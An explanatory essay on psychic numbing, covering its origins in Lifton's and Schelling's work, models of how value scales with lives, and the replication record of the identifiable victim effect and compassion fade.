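# Psychic numbing and how AI developers and regulators weigh harm to one person against harm to many

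## What is psychic numbing?

Psychic numbing is the tendency for people's concern for victims, and the value they put on saving them, to grow less than proportionally with the number of victims. A newspaper reader who is badly distressed by one child's drowning will not be ten thousand times as distressed by ten thousand drownings, and may be less distressed than by the one. Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, used the idea to explain why decent people so often ignore mass murder.

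Most of the evidence comes from students and donors making decisions about charity or imagined public programmes. AI companies and their regulators instead make decisions about harms ranging from the death of one named person, to small or rare harms spread over millions of users, to a disaster that kills many thousands. Does a bias found in individuals lead these organisations to give too little weight to harm to many people? Answering this requires careful definitions, because writers on psychic numbing often treat four separate claims as one, and some of those claims have replicated better than others.

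### Where the idea comes from

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the phrase "psychic numbing" in his work on Hiroshima. When he visited the city in April 1962, he was surprised to find that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study of the bombing in the seventeen years since it happened (Zwigenberg, 2023, *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*). His study, *Death in Life*, appeared in 1967. In Michigan Public's *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope* (2023), Lifton described psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel", one of the ways people close down after great trauma. In an interview shortly before his death, he placed it among the symptoms of post-traumatic stress, where it alternates with anxiety (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025, *War Begets War*).

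The numbing Lifton described affects people who have lived through a catastrophe or who work in the middle of one. It can protect them, because rescue workers who shut off their feelings can go on working. It involves no comparison between one victim and many, so his Hiroshima interviews are not evidence about how concern changes with the size of a death toll, though later writers borrowed his term to describe that change.

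The economist Thomas Schelling came closer to the modern idea in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the essay's best-known passage. In it, a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and strangers overwhelm the post office with small donations. But when a report warns that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more people will die of preventable causes, hardly anyone writes a cheque. The people in the hospital report are statistical victims, which means that others know them only as part of a number or a probability.

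Schelling's main aim in the essay, as *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes, was to find a way to value public safety without pricing any particular person's life. Suppose a cut in air pollution lowers the risk of early death by one in 500,000 for each resident of a city of a million. The cut would be expected to prevent two deaths. Nobody can say whose, but an economist can ask what residents would pay for the small reduction in their own risk. Government agencies now use sums of this kind, called the value of a statistical life, and apply the same sum to the thousandth expected death as to the first. Schelling's essay therefore contains both a classic description of the bias and the beginnings of a method that, in principle, avoids it.

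Slovic's 2007 paper applied the psychology to political responses to genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, about 800,000 people were murdered in 100 days while other governments looked on. In all of 2004, the American network ABC gave the genocide in Darfur 18 minutes on its nightly news, NBC gave it five and CBS three. Slovic argues that attention and mental images produce feeling, that feeling moves people to help, and that large numbers provide neither a focus for attention nor an image. He also grants that each genocide raised its own political and military obstacles, and that his account needs further testing. A government that feared casualties or saw no national interest at stake would also have stayed out of Rwanda, so the case for numbing has to rest mainly on experiments, where a researcher can change the number of victims and keep everything else the same.

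### How value changes with the number of lives

Psychophysical numbing is the claim that each additional life adds value, but less than the one before. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation grows with a physical stimulus. People notice one candle added to a dark room but miss one added to thirty others. For many senses, the relation fits a power function, where sensation equals the stimulus raised to an exponent below one. Some studies of brightness have found an exponent of 0.5, which means that a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

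The same formula can describe the value *V* of saving *N* lives: *V* = *N*^β, with the value of one life set at 1. The exponent β is also the scope elasticity, the percentage change in judged value when the number of people affected changes by one per cent.

| Lives at stake | Proportional value (β = 1) | Square root (β = 0.5) | Compassion fade (β = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
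| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

With proportional value, 10,000 lives count 10,000 times as much as one. With the square root, they count only 100 times as much, so each life counts on average a hundredth as much as a life saved alone, and the last one added counts about half that. Slovic expects people to value saving 87 lives and saving 88 alike if they consider the two prospects separately. On the square-root curve, the 88th life adds about a nineteenth of what the first one did. Studies of brightness cannot establish the exponent for human lives, and 0.5 is only a convenient example here.

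This flattening curve is the value function of prospect theory, applied to lives instead of money. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 to explain how people make risky choices. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. Slovic (2024) recalls in *Valuing life* that when he first saw the function, he ran to Tversky and said "This is terrible", because it implied that a life loses value when others are in danger too.

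On the square-root scale, the weight given to a set of deaths depends on how they are grouped. If someone scores ten accidents that kill 1,000 people each and adds the results, the total is about 316. A single accident that kills the same 10,000 people scores 100. This is a reason to call the pattern incoherent as well as ungenerous. Similarly, a harm spread over many users of a product could get more or less weight depending on whether staff look at each case or at the annual total.

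The claim of psychophysical numbing would be false for a set of judgements if separate groups of people judged different numbers of lives and the value they gave at least doubled whenever the number doubled.

Compassion fade is the stronger claim that total concern or help falls as the number of victims rises. In the table's last column, which uses an illustrative exponent, 10,000 people together count for a tenth as much as one person. Slovic suggests that feeling may be greatest for one victim, begin to decline at two, and collapse at some larger number. Prospect theory does not predict a decline, since its value function flattens but never turns down. If a larger group draws at least as much total concern or help as a smaller one, compassion fade is false, though psychophysical numbing may still be true. The two cannot both be true over the same range of numbers, because an additional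 life cannot both raise the total and lower it. A total that stays level as the number grows is the borderline case between them.

### How value changes with identity

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, described person than to unnamed people in the same need, regardless of how many victims there are. The standard example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that a case like hers differs from a statistic in at least four ways. The public sees vivid details of the victim. She is certain to die without a rescue, whereas a statistical death is only probable. She is the only person at risk, so a rescue saves everyone in the group. And people decide what to do after the accident, when questions of blame have already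 arisen, instead of before it. Any one of these differences could alone have produced the donations.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, made an even simpler comparison. Their laboratory subjects could compensate other people who lost money, and were more willing to do so when the losers had already been determined than when the draw was still to come, though they learned nothing personal about the losers in either case. This is a fair test of the effect because it holds the number of victims and their need constant and changes only whether the victim is a particular person. If subjects had helped equally in both cases, the effect would have failed the test.

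Many tests don't separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of the number of victims. Small (2010) describes the identifiable victim effect as a tendency to concentrate resources on a single identifiable victim when they could save more lives if spread among unidentified ones, a comparison that changes both identity and number. In an interview on the podcast Social Science Bites, she says that researchers sometimes test the effect by comparing one victim with a larger set, and that this "gets a bit confusing". If a charity raises more with one hungry girl's photograph than with figures about millions of hungry people, the gap could come from her being identified, from her being only one person, or from both.

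Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both the number of victims and how much people knew about them. They proposed the singularity effect, in which identification raises help for one person but not for a group. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight who needed a life-saving drug. The total cost was 1.5 million shekels in both cases. Some students learned nothing more; others learned the children's ages, or ages and names, or ages and names with a photograph. For a single child, the average amount students said they would give rose from 47 shekels with no identification to 84 with all three details. For eight children, it barely changed, from 44 to 43. Evidence that names and photographs raise help for a group as much as for one person would refute the singularity effect.

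The same figures show why the claims need separate names. Eight identified children drew about half as much as one, which is compassion fade. Eight unidentified children drew nearly the same amount as one, so there the students ignored the number rather than favoring the single child. These averages are rough, because each condition had about thirty students and their answers varied widely. The test for the singularity effect only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p < 0.042). Slovic has since used "singularity effect" more loosely, for the high value people place on the first or only life at risk. That claim is about number, so evidence for it does not show that identification affects groups differently from individuals.

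### What an experiment can measure

Each of Kogut and Ritov's students saw one version of the story, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people see two options side by side, and the results can change. Slovic reports that when the same researchers asked people to choose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. People therefore respond weakly to number when they have nothing to compare it with, but most do not believe in principle that one child matters more than seven.

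The correction may be only partial, though. Someone on the square-root curve values seven children 2.6 times as much as one, so they would also choose the seven. Their choice shows which option they value more, but gives little indication of how much more. An agency that compares hazards side by side might therefore rank them correctly and still give the largest far less than proportional weight.

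Experiments also differ in whether they record how people feel, what they say a life or a programme is worth, or what they do. These measures are less closely related than the theory's simple chain from feeling to helping would suggest. Slovic describes a study in which Swedish students could give their earnings to a girl from Mali, a boy from Mali, or both together. The correlation between their feelings about donating and the size of the gift was 0.52 for either child alone, but only 0.19 for the pair.

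Donations are a doubtful measure of how much people value lives. A student with a few dollars to spare may give them all to help one child and have no more to give for eight. Donations that stay the same as the number of children rises may reflect what people can afford or what they consider their fair share. Someone who gives the same amount to both appeals may still vote for a health budget that treats every life equally. Behaviour is even less direct evidence of psychic numbing in companies and governments. An organisation has no feelings to go numb, though its staff do, and the evidence available is its rules, budgets, thresholds and speed of response.

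### Too little weight, compared with what?

A decision-maker under-weights a harm to many people by giving it less than proportional weight. Ten equal injuries should count ten times as much as one, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths should count as much as a thousand certain deaths. Spending is an imperfect guide to the weight given to a harm, because a regulator may spend less per life on a large danger when prevention is cheap or when nobody knows how to prevent it.

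Proportional weight can be disputed as either too little or too much. Slovic allows that large losses may deserve more than proportional weight when they threaten a community's survival, so that the value curve bends upward as the toll rises. The philosopher John Taurek argues in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the standard gives numbers too much weight. He imagines having a life-saving drug and six people who will die without it. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think he should obviously save the five. Taurek writes that he "cannot accept this view", and if he is right, someone who gives the whole supply to the one person has not made an arithmetic mistake. Others defend special concern for identified victims on moral grounds.

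Regulators can less easily side with Taurek, at least when they use the value of a statistical life. A government that multiplies a fixed sum by the number of expected deaths has already accepted that harm should be weighed in proportion to the number of deaths, and critics can fairly hold it to that rule.

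## Does one named victim draw more help than many unnamed ones?

The best-known evidence that one named victim draws more help comes from letters about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills each to answer a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Half of the letters contained statistics on hunger in Africa, such as the more than 11 million Ethiopians who needed food immediately. The rest had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor girl in Mali who faced severe hunger or even starvation. Participants sealed their donation in an envelope, so nobody watched them decide.

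Half of the participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect, with Jessica McClure's rescue from the well as the example. The researchers wanted to know whether people who learn about the bias correct it, and whether they do so by giving more to the many or less to the one. The average gifts were:

| | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson first | $1.26 | $1.36 |

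Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as to the victims described by statistics. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because it cut gifts to Rokia by about half. Gifts to the statistical victims rose by nine cents, which could easily be chance. The researchers wrote, "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," though they thought deliberation might increase giving to people who arouse little sympathy at first, such as foreigners.

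They then tried to rule out other explanations. Participants told that people give more to specific victims might have taken this to mean that people give too much, so in a second experiment half of them instead read that people give less to statistics. The wording made no difference. A third experiment dropped the lesson and printed the statistics alongside Rokia's story. Rokia's story drew $2.38 alone but $1.43 with the statistics, hardly more than the $1.14 for the statistics alone. In a fourth experiment, some participants first did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute, while others wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia less, but neither exercise changed what people gave in response to the statistics.

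There are two problems with concluding from these results that sympathy outweighed calculation. First, five dollars can change one girl's life but has almost no effect on a famine, so participants may have cared about all the victims and still preferred the gift that would achieve something. Small and colleagues reply that solving a few arithmetic problems about moving objects shouldn't alter how large a famine looks. Second, in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated for Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), which is suggestive, but each group had only about thirty people.

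Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the first and third experiments with hypothetical donations. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. They found no advantage for the identified victim. The effect size, measured as partial eta squared, was .000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .000 to .003. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, so identification explained at most about 0.3 per cent of the variation in giving. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in an open-science network's atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original study and classes it as failed. The failure also weakens the finding about teaching, which depends on there being a gap for the lesson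 to remove.

### One sick child or eight

Rokia is both named and a single person, so the letters about her cannot separate the effect of identity from the effect of number. Kogut and Ritov separated the two by comparing gifts for one sick child with gifts for eight. Their design also addresses the worry about futile gifts, because the drug would save either all eight children or none. In their first experiment, identification raised gifts for one child but not for eight, and the difference was significant only when identification included a photograph. Students who learned only the single child's age offered 26 shekels, less than the 47 offered by students who were given no identifying details.

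In a second experiment, 112 students said how much they would give and how much the story had upset them. Identifying a single child raised the average offer from 36 shekels to 53. Identifying a group of eight lowered it from 45 to 30, though that drop could be due to chance. Students who read about one identified child were also the most upset, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale, while the other groups averaged between 4.0 and 4.4. Ratings of sympathy and compassion barely differed between groups, so only the distress ratings support the emotional explanation.

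The third experiment used real money. Each of 78 students received ten shekels for taking part and could donate any amount, even more than the ten shekels, to an Israeli organisation that helps children with cancer. Donations averaged 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight. All the children had names and photographs, so the result is evidence for compassion fade but does not test whether identifying victims increases donations.

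*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, 1,835 of whom remained after exclusions under rules set in advance. Kogut and Ritov supplied their materials, and the new study used the same photographs, slightly distorted to protect the children. Participants imagined they had just earned $5 and chose how many whole dollars to give. About 230 people read each version of the story, compared with 28 in the original.

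The crucial test is whether identification affects gifts more for one child than for eight. This interaction between number and identity had an effect size of .062 in the original study and .00 in the replication. In the replication, identification did not raise gifts for the single child, and one child received about the same as eight.

The $5 limit on gifts may have hidden an interaction. The average gift was around $3 in every condition, and 36 per cent of those who read about identified American children gave the full $5. Some of them might have offered more if they could, as the Israeli students were able to. But participants also rated their distress and sympathy on seven-point scales, to which the limit didn't apply, and those ratings showed no interaction either. In the original study, distress explained the gifts.

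People who offer $3 for one child and $3 for eight are still responding oddly to numbers because, as Majumder and colleagues note, a larger tragedy should attract more help, other things being equal. Their result counts against the singularity effect and compassion fade, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that the value people place on helping grows more slowly than the number of victims. A $5 budget is a poor way to test that claim, and studies that vary the number of lives at risk test it more directly.

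### How big is the effect on average?

Single experiments can fail by bad luck, so it helps to pool them. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. They expressed each as a correlation, *r*, which is zero if identification makes no difference and positive if it increases help. The average was .05, with a confidence interval from .003 to .10. Averages for some of the subgroups were:

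| Comparisons included | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| All 41 | .05 |
| One identified victim | .10 |
| A group of identified victims | −.09 |
| Unidentified victim was one person | .13 |
| Unidentified victims were a group | .01 |
| Photograph shown | .07 |
| No photograph shown | .01 |
| Real donations | .08 |

The contrast between one identified victim and an identified group was statistically significant, which fits the singularity effect. The contrast between one unidentified victim and an unidentified group just missed significance. The remaining contrasts were even weaker and may be noise. The average was almost zero in the row with a group of unidentified victims, which comes closest to the popular claim that one named child draws more help than thousands of unnamed people.

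Even .05 may be too high because of publication bias. Suppose twenty teams test an effect that does not exist. By chance, one or two may find a difference that looks convincing. If journals publish those results and the other teams don't publish theirs, anyone who averages the published studies will find an effect. Lee and Feeley checked for this bias by plotting the size of each result against its precision. Missing null results tend to make such a plot lopsided, and theirs was not seriously so.

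Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same 41 comparisons using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many statistical models to the data. Some of the models assume that journals tended not to publish weak findings, and some fix the average effect at exactly zero. The method then averages the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. Majumder and colleagues report that the reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias and an average effect of *r* = .002. The data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

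A correlation of .05 corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the first Rokia experiment, where gifts had a standard deviation of about $2, that would be about 20 cents a person. This is far less than the $1.66 gap that Small and colleagues found, but it would still add 17 per cent to the $1.17 that people gave in response to statistics, which would matter to a charity sending a million letters. A correlation of .002 corresponds to less than one cent a person.

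The early experiments could establish little about effects this small. A researcher needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of .05, and almost a million in each group for an effect of .002. With thirty people in a group, only a very large difference reaches significance, so a small study that detects a small effect will almost always exaggerate it.

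The corrected figure may be too low. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a general critique of robust Bayesian meta-analysis, describes two ways the method can shrink a real effect. The method's default assumptions treat small effects as more plausible than large ones, and its final average includes models that set the effect at zero. In the critique's example, a true effect of .20 comes out as .05. An average near zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel out, and Lee and Feeley's comparisons varied considerably. Their 41 comparisons include the one between Rokia and the statistics after the lesson, where Small and colleagues expected the gap to disappear.

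The .002 estimate therefore shouldn't be treated as accurate to three decimal places, but the evidence for a tiny average effect doesn't depend on the correction. The three studies with the greatest statistical power in the set all found effects close to zero, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found *r* = .004.

### What the 2026 reviews add

René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam searched research on charitable giving for findings that replicate. Their preprint, *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, lists the identifiable victim effect among those that do not, according to Lake (2026) in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. The effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. But about 60 per cent of replications reached the same conclusion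 as the original study, and the findings on matched funding and direct requests for money both held up.

One technique that has held up, "unit asking", starts from a single victim. A fundraiser asks donors to consider helping one person before asking how much they would give to help many. Thinking about one person may therefore increase help for a group by giving donors a figure to multiply, whether or not they know the person's name.

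Bekkers and colleagues also automatically checked papers about giving for statistical errors. In 13 per cent of the papers they could check, an error changed whether a result counted as significant, and 70 per cent of those errors favoured the researchers' own hypothesis. Random errors would do so only about half the time, so errors like these can bias a literature towards positive results even if journals publish everything they receive.

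Another 2026 review, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* by Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, appears to reach a different conclusion. It combined 21 systematic reviews and listed emphasising individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise more money. But its literature search ended in March 2021, before either of the failed replications appeared. Its advice also relies on a 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, which found that larger groups of victims attracted somewhat less help (*r* = −.11). Because that result concerns the number of victims, it offers some support for compassion fade but doesn't show that adding a name and a face will raise donations.

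Identifying a victim does little to increase giving, but people who feel more empathy do give more. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026), in *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism*, pooled 416 results from 74,797 participants and found a correlation of *r* = .25 between empathy and giving. People who thought a gift would be effective also gave more. That correlation was .42 when researchers only measured beliefs about effectiveness, but .03, with a confidence interval that included zero, when they changed those beliefs by experiment.

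This gap casts some doubt on the emotional account of the identifiable victim effect, in which a name and photograph produce feeling and the feeling leads to a gift. Kogut and Ritov found that distressed students offered more, but generous people may be more easily distressed. Majumder and colleagues also found that stronger feelings went with larger gifts, but identifying the victims changed neither. Feelings can strongly influence giving even if a photograph in an appeal does little to produce them.

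### Can defenders explain the failures?

Defenders can point out that both replications used imaginary money. People can be generous with money they don't have, which may hide differences that would appear if they had to pay. Lee and Feeley's analysis found a small but reliable effect on real donations. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, also used real contributions and again found that identification mattered mainly for a single victim.

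This is a reasonable defence of the Rokia result, which came from real gifts. It is weaker for the sick children, because the original experiment that Majumder and colleagues repeated was also hypothetical. If the effect appeared in 112 students with imaginary money, it should also have appeared in 1,835 adults. The effect also failed to appear in the field experiments that Bekkers and colleagues reviewed, which took place outside the laboratory.

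The cleanest real-money evidence comes from *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, which Lee and Feeley left out because the people receiving help were not victims of serious harm. In the laboratory, students gave an average of $3.42 to someone already picked by a draw and $2.12 to someone about to be picked. The researchers then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, to build a home for a poor family. People gave an average of $2.93 when told the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when told it would choose later. Nobody learned which family it was, so neither a name nor a photograph can explain the difference. Both results were statistically significant, though the second only just (p = 0.05), and both should be replicated with large samples.

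Less vivid photographs may also explain the failures. In Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, only the version with a photograph differed significantly from no identification, and Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the same photographs. A clear picture of a child's face might have moved people more. The replicators respond that if the effect depends on one particular set of pictures, charities and theorists have relied on it too heavily. That seems right for any general claim about human compassion, but the effect could still help a fundraiser who has a very good photograph.

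Culture doesn't easily explain why Majumder and colleagues found no sign of a preference for a single victim. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, proposed that this preference belongs to individualistic cultures. When they primed people to think in collectivist terms, the participants gave similar amounts to one victim and to a group. If so, the effect should be easy to find in the United States, one of the most individualistic countries, but Majumder and colleagues' participants were American.

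Kogut and Ritov suggested that the effect might occur only for victims from the donor's own group, since all the children in their experiments were, in some sense, from the same group as the students. Majumder and colleagues tested this by describing some of the identified children as American and others as Russian. Participants offered no more for one American child than for eight. They did offer less for Russian children than for American ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether there was one child or eight.

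*Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025), a registered report with 1,403 Americans, also found a preference for one's own group. The effect was about half a standard deviation, five times Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average for the effect of identifying a victim. A name such as "Anastasia" or "Emily" may therefore affect donations mainly by telling donors which group a child belongs to.

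### What may still be claimed

There is no longer good support for the general claim that people give more to identified victims than to unidentified ones in the same need, or for the stronger claim that one named child draws more help than many unnamed ones. People gave more in response to Rokia than to statistics in small experiments, but not in the preregistered replication.

It is still possible that real donations rise modestly in the narrower case where people see a photograph of one child who is not to blame for their plight. The average effect for a single identified victim was about .10 before any correction for publication bias. A preregistered experiment with real money and about 400 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size, and several thousand people would be enough to detect an effect half that size.

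The failed replications used appeal letters, which reproduce little of what set Jessica McClure's case apart from a statistic, so they don't settle whether a case like hers can move the public. The experiments do make it unlikely that identification alone explains the remarkable donations to her family.

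## Does each further life at risk count for less?

If every life counts equally, two rescues that save the same number of people should be worth the same, however many others are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested whether people judge rescues this way. They asked 54 students to play an official in a small developing country and consider four programmes that cost about the same. One would improve the country's roads and another would reduce unemployment. The other two would each save 4,500 lives by sending clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera in Zaire, one to a camp of 11,000 and the other to a camp of 250,000.

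The students compared the programmes in pairs but never saw the two camps together. On a scale from −6 to 6, they slightly preferred helping refugees over building roads or creating jobs when the camp was small (0.45), and slightly preferred roads or jobs when it was large (−0.20). At the end, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the small camp, although nearly everyone had just agreed that both programmes would save the same number.

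Prospect theory predicts this preference if people think of a rescue as a cut in the death toll. Suppose everyone in a camp would die without the water. On the square-root scale, 11,000 deaths score 105 and 6,500 score 81, so the water lowers the small camp's score by 24 points. It lowers the large camp's score by less than five, from 500 to about 495. But someone who thinks only of the 4,500 people saved starts from zero in both camps and should value the programmes equally.

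The researchers then tested 162 students another way. A small country could send a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. The students read about one camp at a time, rated the benefit of the plane from 0 to 8, and decided whether to send it. The plane might raise the supply of clean water from 5 to 50 per cent of what the sick needed in a small camp, but from 5 to only 7 per cent in a large one. The average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would send the plane 93 per cent of the time for small camps and 59 per cent for large ones.

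Practical worries don't seem to explain why the students preferred to help small camps. Scarce water might start a riot in a crowded camp, or the people the plane saved might soon catch cholera again. Both dangers would be greatest in a large camp with hardly any clean water, so the plane should have looked least useful there. The students marked down large camps just as much when 93 per cent of the need was already covered.

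### A result that reversed

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both procedures in five data collections with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The water-plane result replicated twice, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) of .62 and .24, compared with .55 in the original. The result of the comparison with roads and jobs reversed all three times, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives out of 250,000. These reversed effects were about as large as the original effect. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists this as the only replication of the study and records its outcome as mixed.

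People have different tasks in the two procedures. In the paired comparison, the refugees compete with the official's own country for money. A camp of 250,000 may make the refugee crisis look more urgent than bad roads, which would favour the larger camp. Ziano and colleagues list the priority people give to their own country as a possible cause of the reversal. In the water-plane task, nothing competes with the refugees, and students see on every page what percentage of the need the plane would meet. A student rating "benefit" from 0 to 8 may simply use that percentage.

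The water-plane result is therefore solid but narrow. People value a rescue less when they judge it alone and can see that it solves only a small part of the problem. The reversals are evidence against the broader claim that a larger tragedy always makes a given number of lives seem less valuable.

A third task in the original study shows how much the form of the question matters. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a foundation and to state the smallest number of lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent required the treatment to save more lives when the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. These students would pay up to about $1,100 per life for the smaller disease, but only $100 for the larger. Another 28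 per cent named the same number regardless of the death toll. Their median was 100 lives, or $100,000 per life, far more than the first group would pay for either disease.

The same students then ranked three treatments with all the figures side by side. Most put the treatment that saved the most lives first, even though it prevented only 7 per cent of the deaths from its disease. Only about 16 per cent ranked the treatments by the proportion saved. Wording can matter just as much. In an earlier experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe, people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. The exponent was 0.32, so a war with ten times the deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so the judged size was almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

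### Paying to save one life or ten thousand

The camp experiments keep the number of lives saved constant and change how many others are in danger. A more direct test varies the number saved. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people living in Britain to imagine being a government minister with money to prevent flood deaths. Participants considered twelve projects, six in Britain and six abroad, and could give each up to £100,000. They were told not to spend unnecessarily, because the money could also go to other good causes.

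The table gives their average offers for projects in Britain. The last column shows what they would have offered if they had valued every life at the amount they offered for one.

| Lives saved | Offer per life | Total offer | Total if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 | £65,875 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 | £421,600 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 | about £142 million |

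The total offer kept rising with the number of lives, but the amount per life fell steeply. Across all the projects, each tenfold increase in lives added about £13,800 to the offer. Between one life and 32, the total rose by only 75 per cent, a scope elasticity of about 0.16, which is severe psychophysical numbing. Offers for foreign projects were slightly lower but followed much the same pattern.

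The last row is weak evidence, because the cap allowed at most £9.25 per life for a group that large. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler argue that the cap cannot explain the earlier drop, because only two or three of the 25 participants gave the maximum for one, five or 32 lives. That is fair, but those few people strongly affect the averages. Two people who give £100,000 for a single life contribute £8,000 of the £13,175 average, and three contribute £12,000. They could not offer more for a larger group. Without them, the average offer would have started lower and risen faster. Even then, it could have risen at most about twelvefold between one life and 32, whereas valuing each life equally would require a 32-fold rise.

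The participants also did not know what each project would cost. A flood wall that protects five people may cost little more than one that protects a single person, so a sensible minister might offer similar sums for both without valuing the lives differently. This could explain part of the flattening, and a larger study could test it by stating the costs.

### Does total concern ever fall?

The same 25 people read 200 short headlines in a brain scanner about real people at risk of death, in groups ranging from one to tens of thousands. When the victims were in Britain, many parts of the brain responded less as the number rose, including an area that helps people imagine another person's point of view, and no part responded more. When the victims were abroad, the response was low for one person, higher for groups of two to 500, and low again for larger groups. Headlines about losing lottery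 credits produced stronger responses as the losses grew, the opposite of the pattern for British victims.

The brain scans do not show that people cared less about more victims, although the falling activity looks like compassion fade. Participants offered more money to save more lives, and when they rated the headlines afterwards, they felt worse about those with more victims. In three regions linked to feeling other people's pain, the difference between the response to deaths and the response to survivals also grew with the number of people. The sample was small, and the researchers tested for the rise and fall with foreign victims only after noticing it in their graphs. The scans are still interesting evidence about how the brain handles large numbers.

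The main experimental evidence for compassion fade comes from *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014). Swedish students saw photographs and descriptions of Rokia, a boy called Moussa, or both children. With imaginary money, 208 students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. When another 168 students gave from real earnings, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, a difference that is significant only on a one-sided test. In a further experiment, 107 students responded to one, two and eight children, knowing that one of their answers would determine a real donation. Average gifts fell from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor. This decline is statistically clear but modest, at 14 per cent from one child to eight, so the failure to respond to number was mostly a matter of students giving about the same amount however many children there were.

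Västfjäll and colleagues also tested whether each further death counts for less when people try to limit deaths. They asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for a leaking chemical train. Plan A would kill either 60 or 40 people, with equal probability. Plan B would kill either 150 people or nobody, and about half the students chose it. When one named engineer would die even in plan B's better outcome, only 34 per cent chose it. With two engineers, 33 per cent did, and with three, 40 per cent, though the rise at three could be due to chance. The second and third deaths therefore made little difference, as numbing predicts. The first death made a large difference, but it also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had given as their reason for choosing plan B.

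Pooled results point towards a small decline in help as the number of people in need grows. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019) covers 95 samples with 13,259 people and reports a correlation of −.11 between group size and help, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The decline appeared both in what people said they would do and in what they did. An average like this can come from many small studies, and two large experiments since then found no decline. Majumder and colleagues' 1,835 American participants offered about the same for one sick child as for eight. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues showed 1,177 Americans either one or eight children from Darfur. Those who saw eight felt more compassion and offered no less money.

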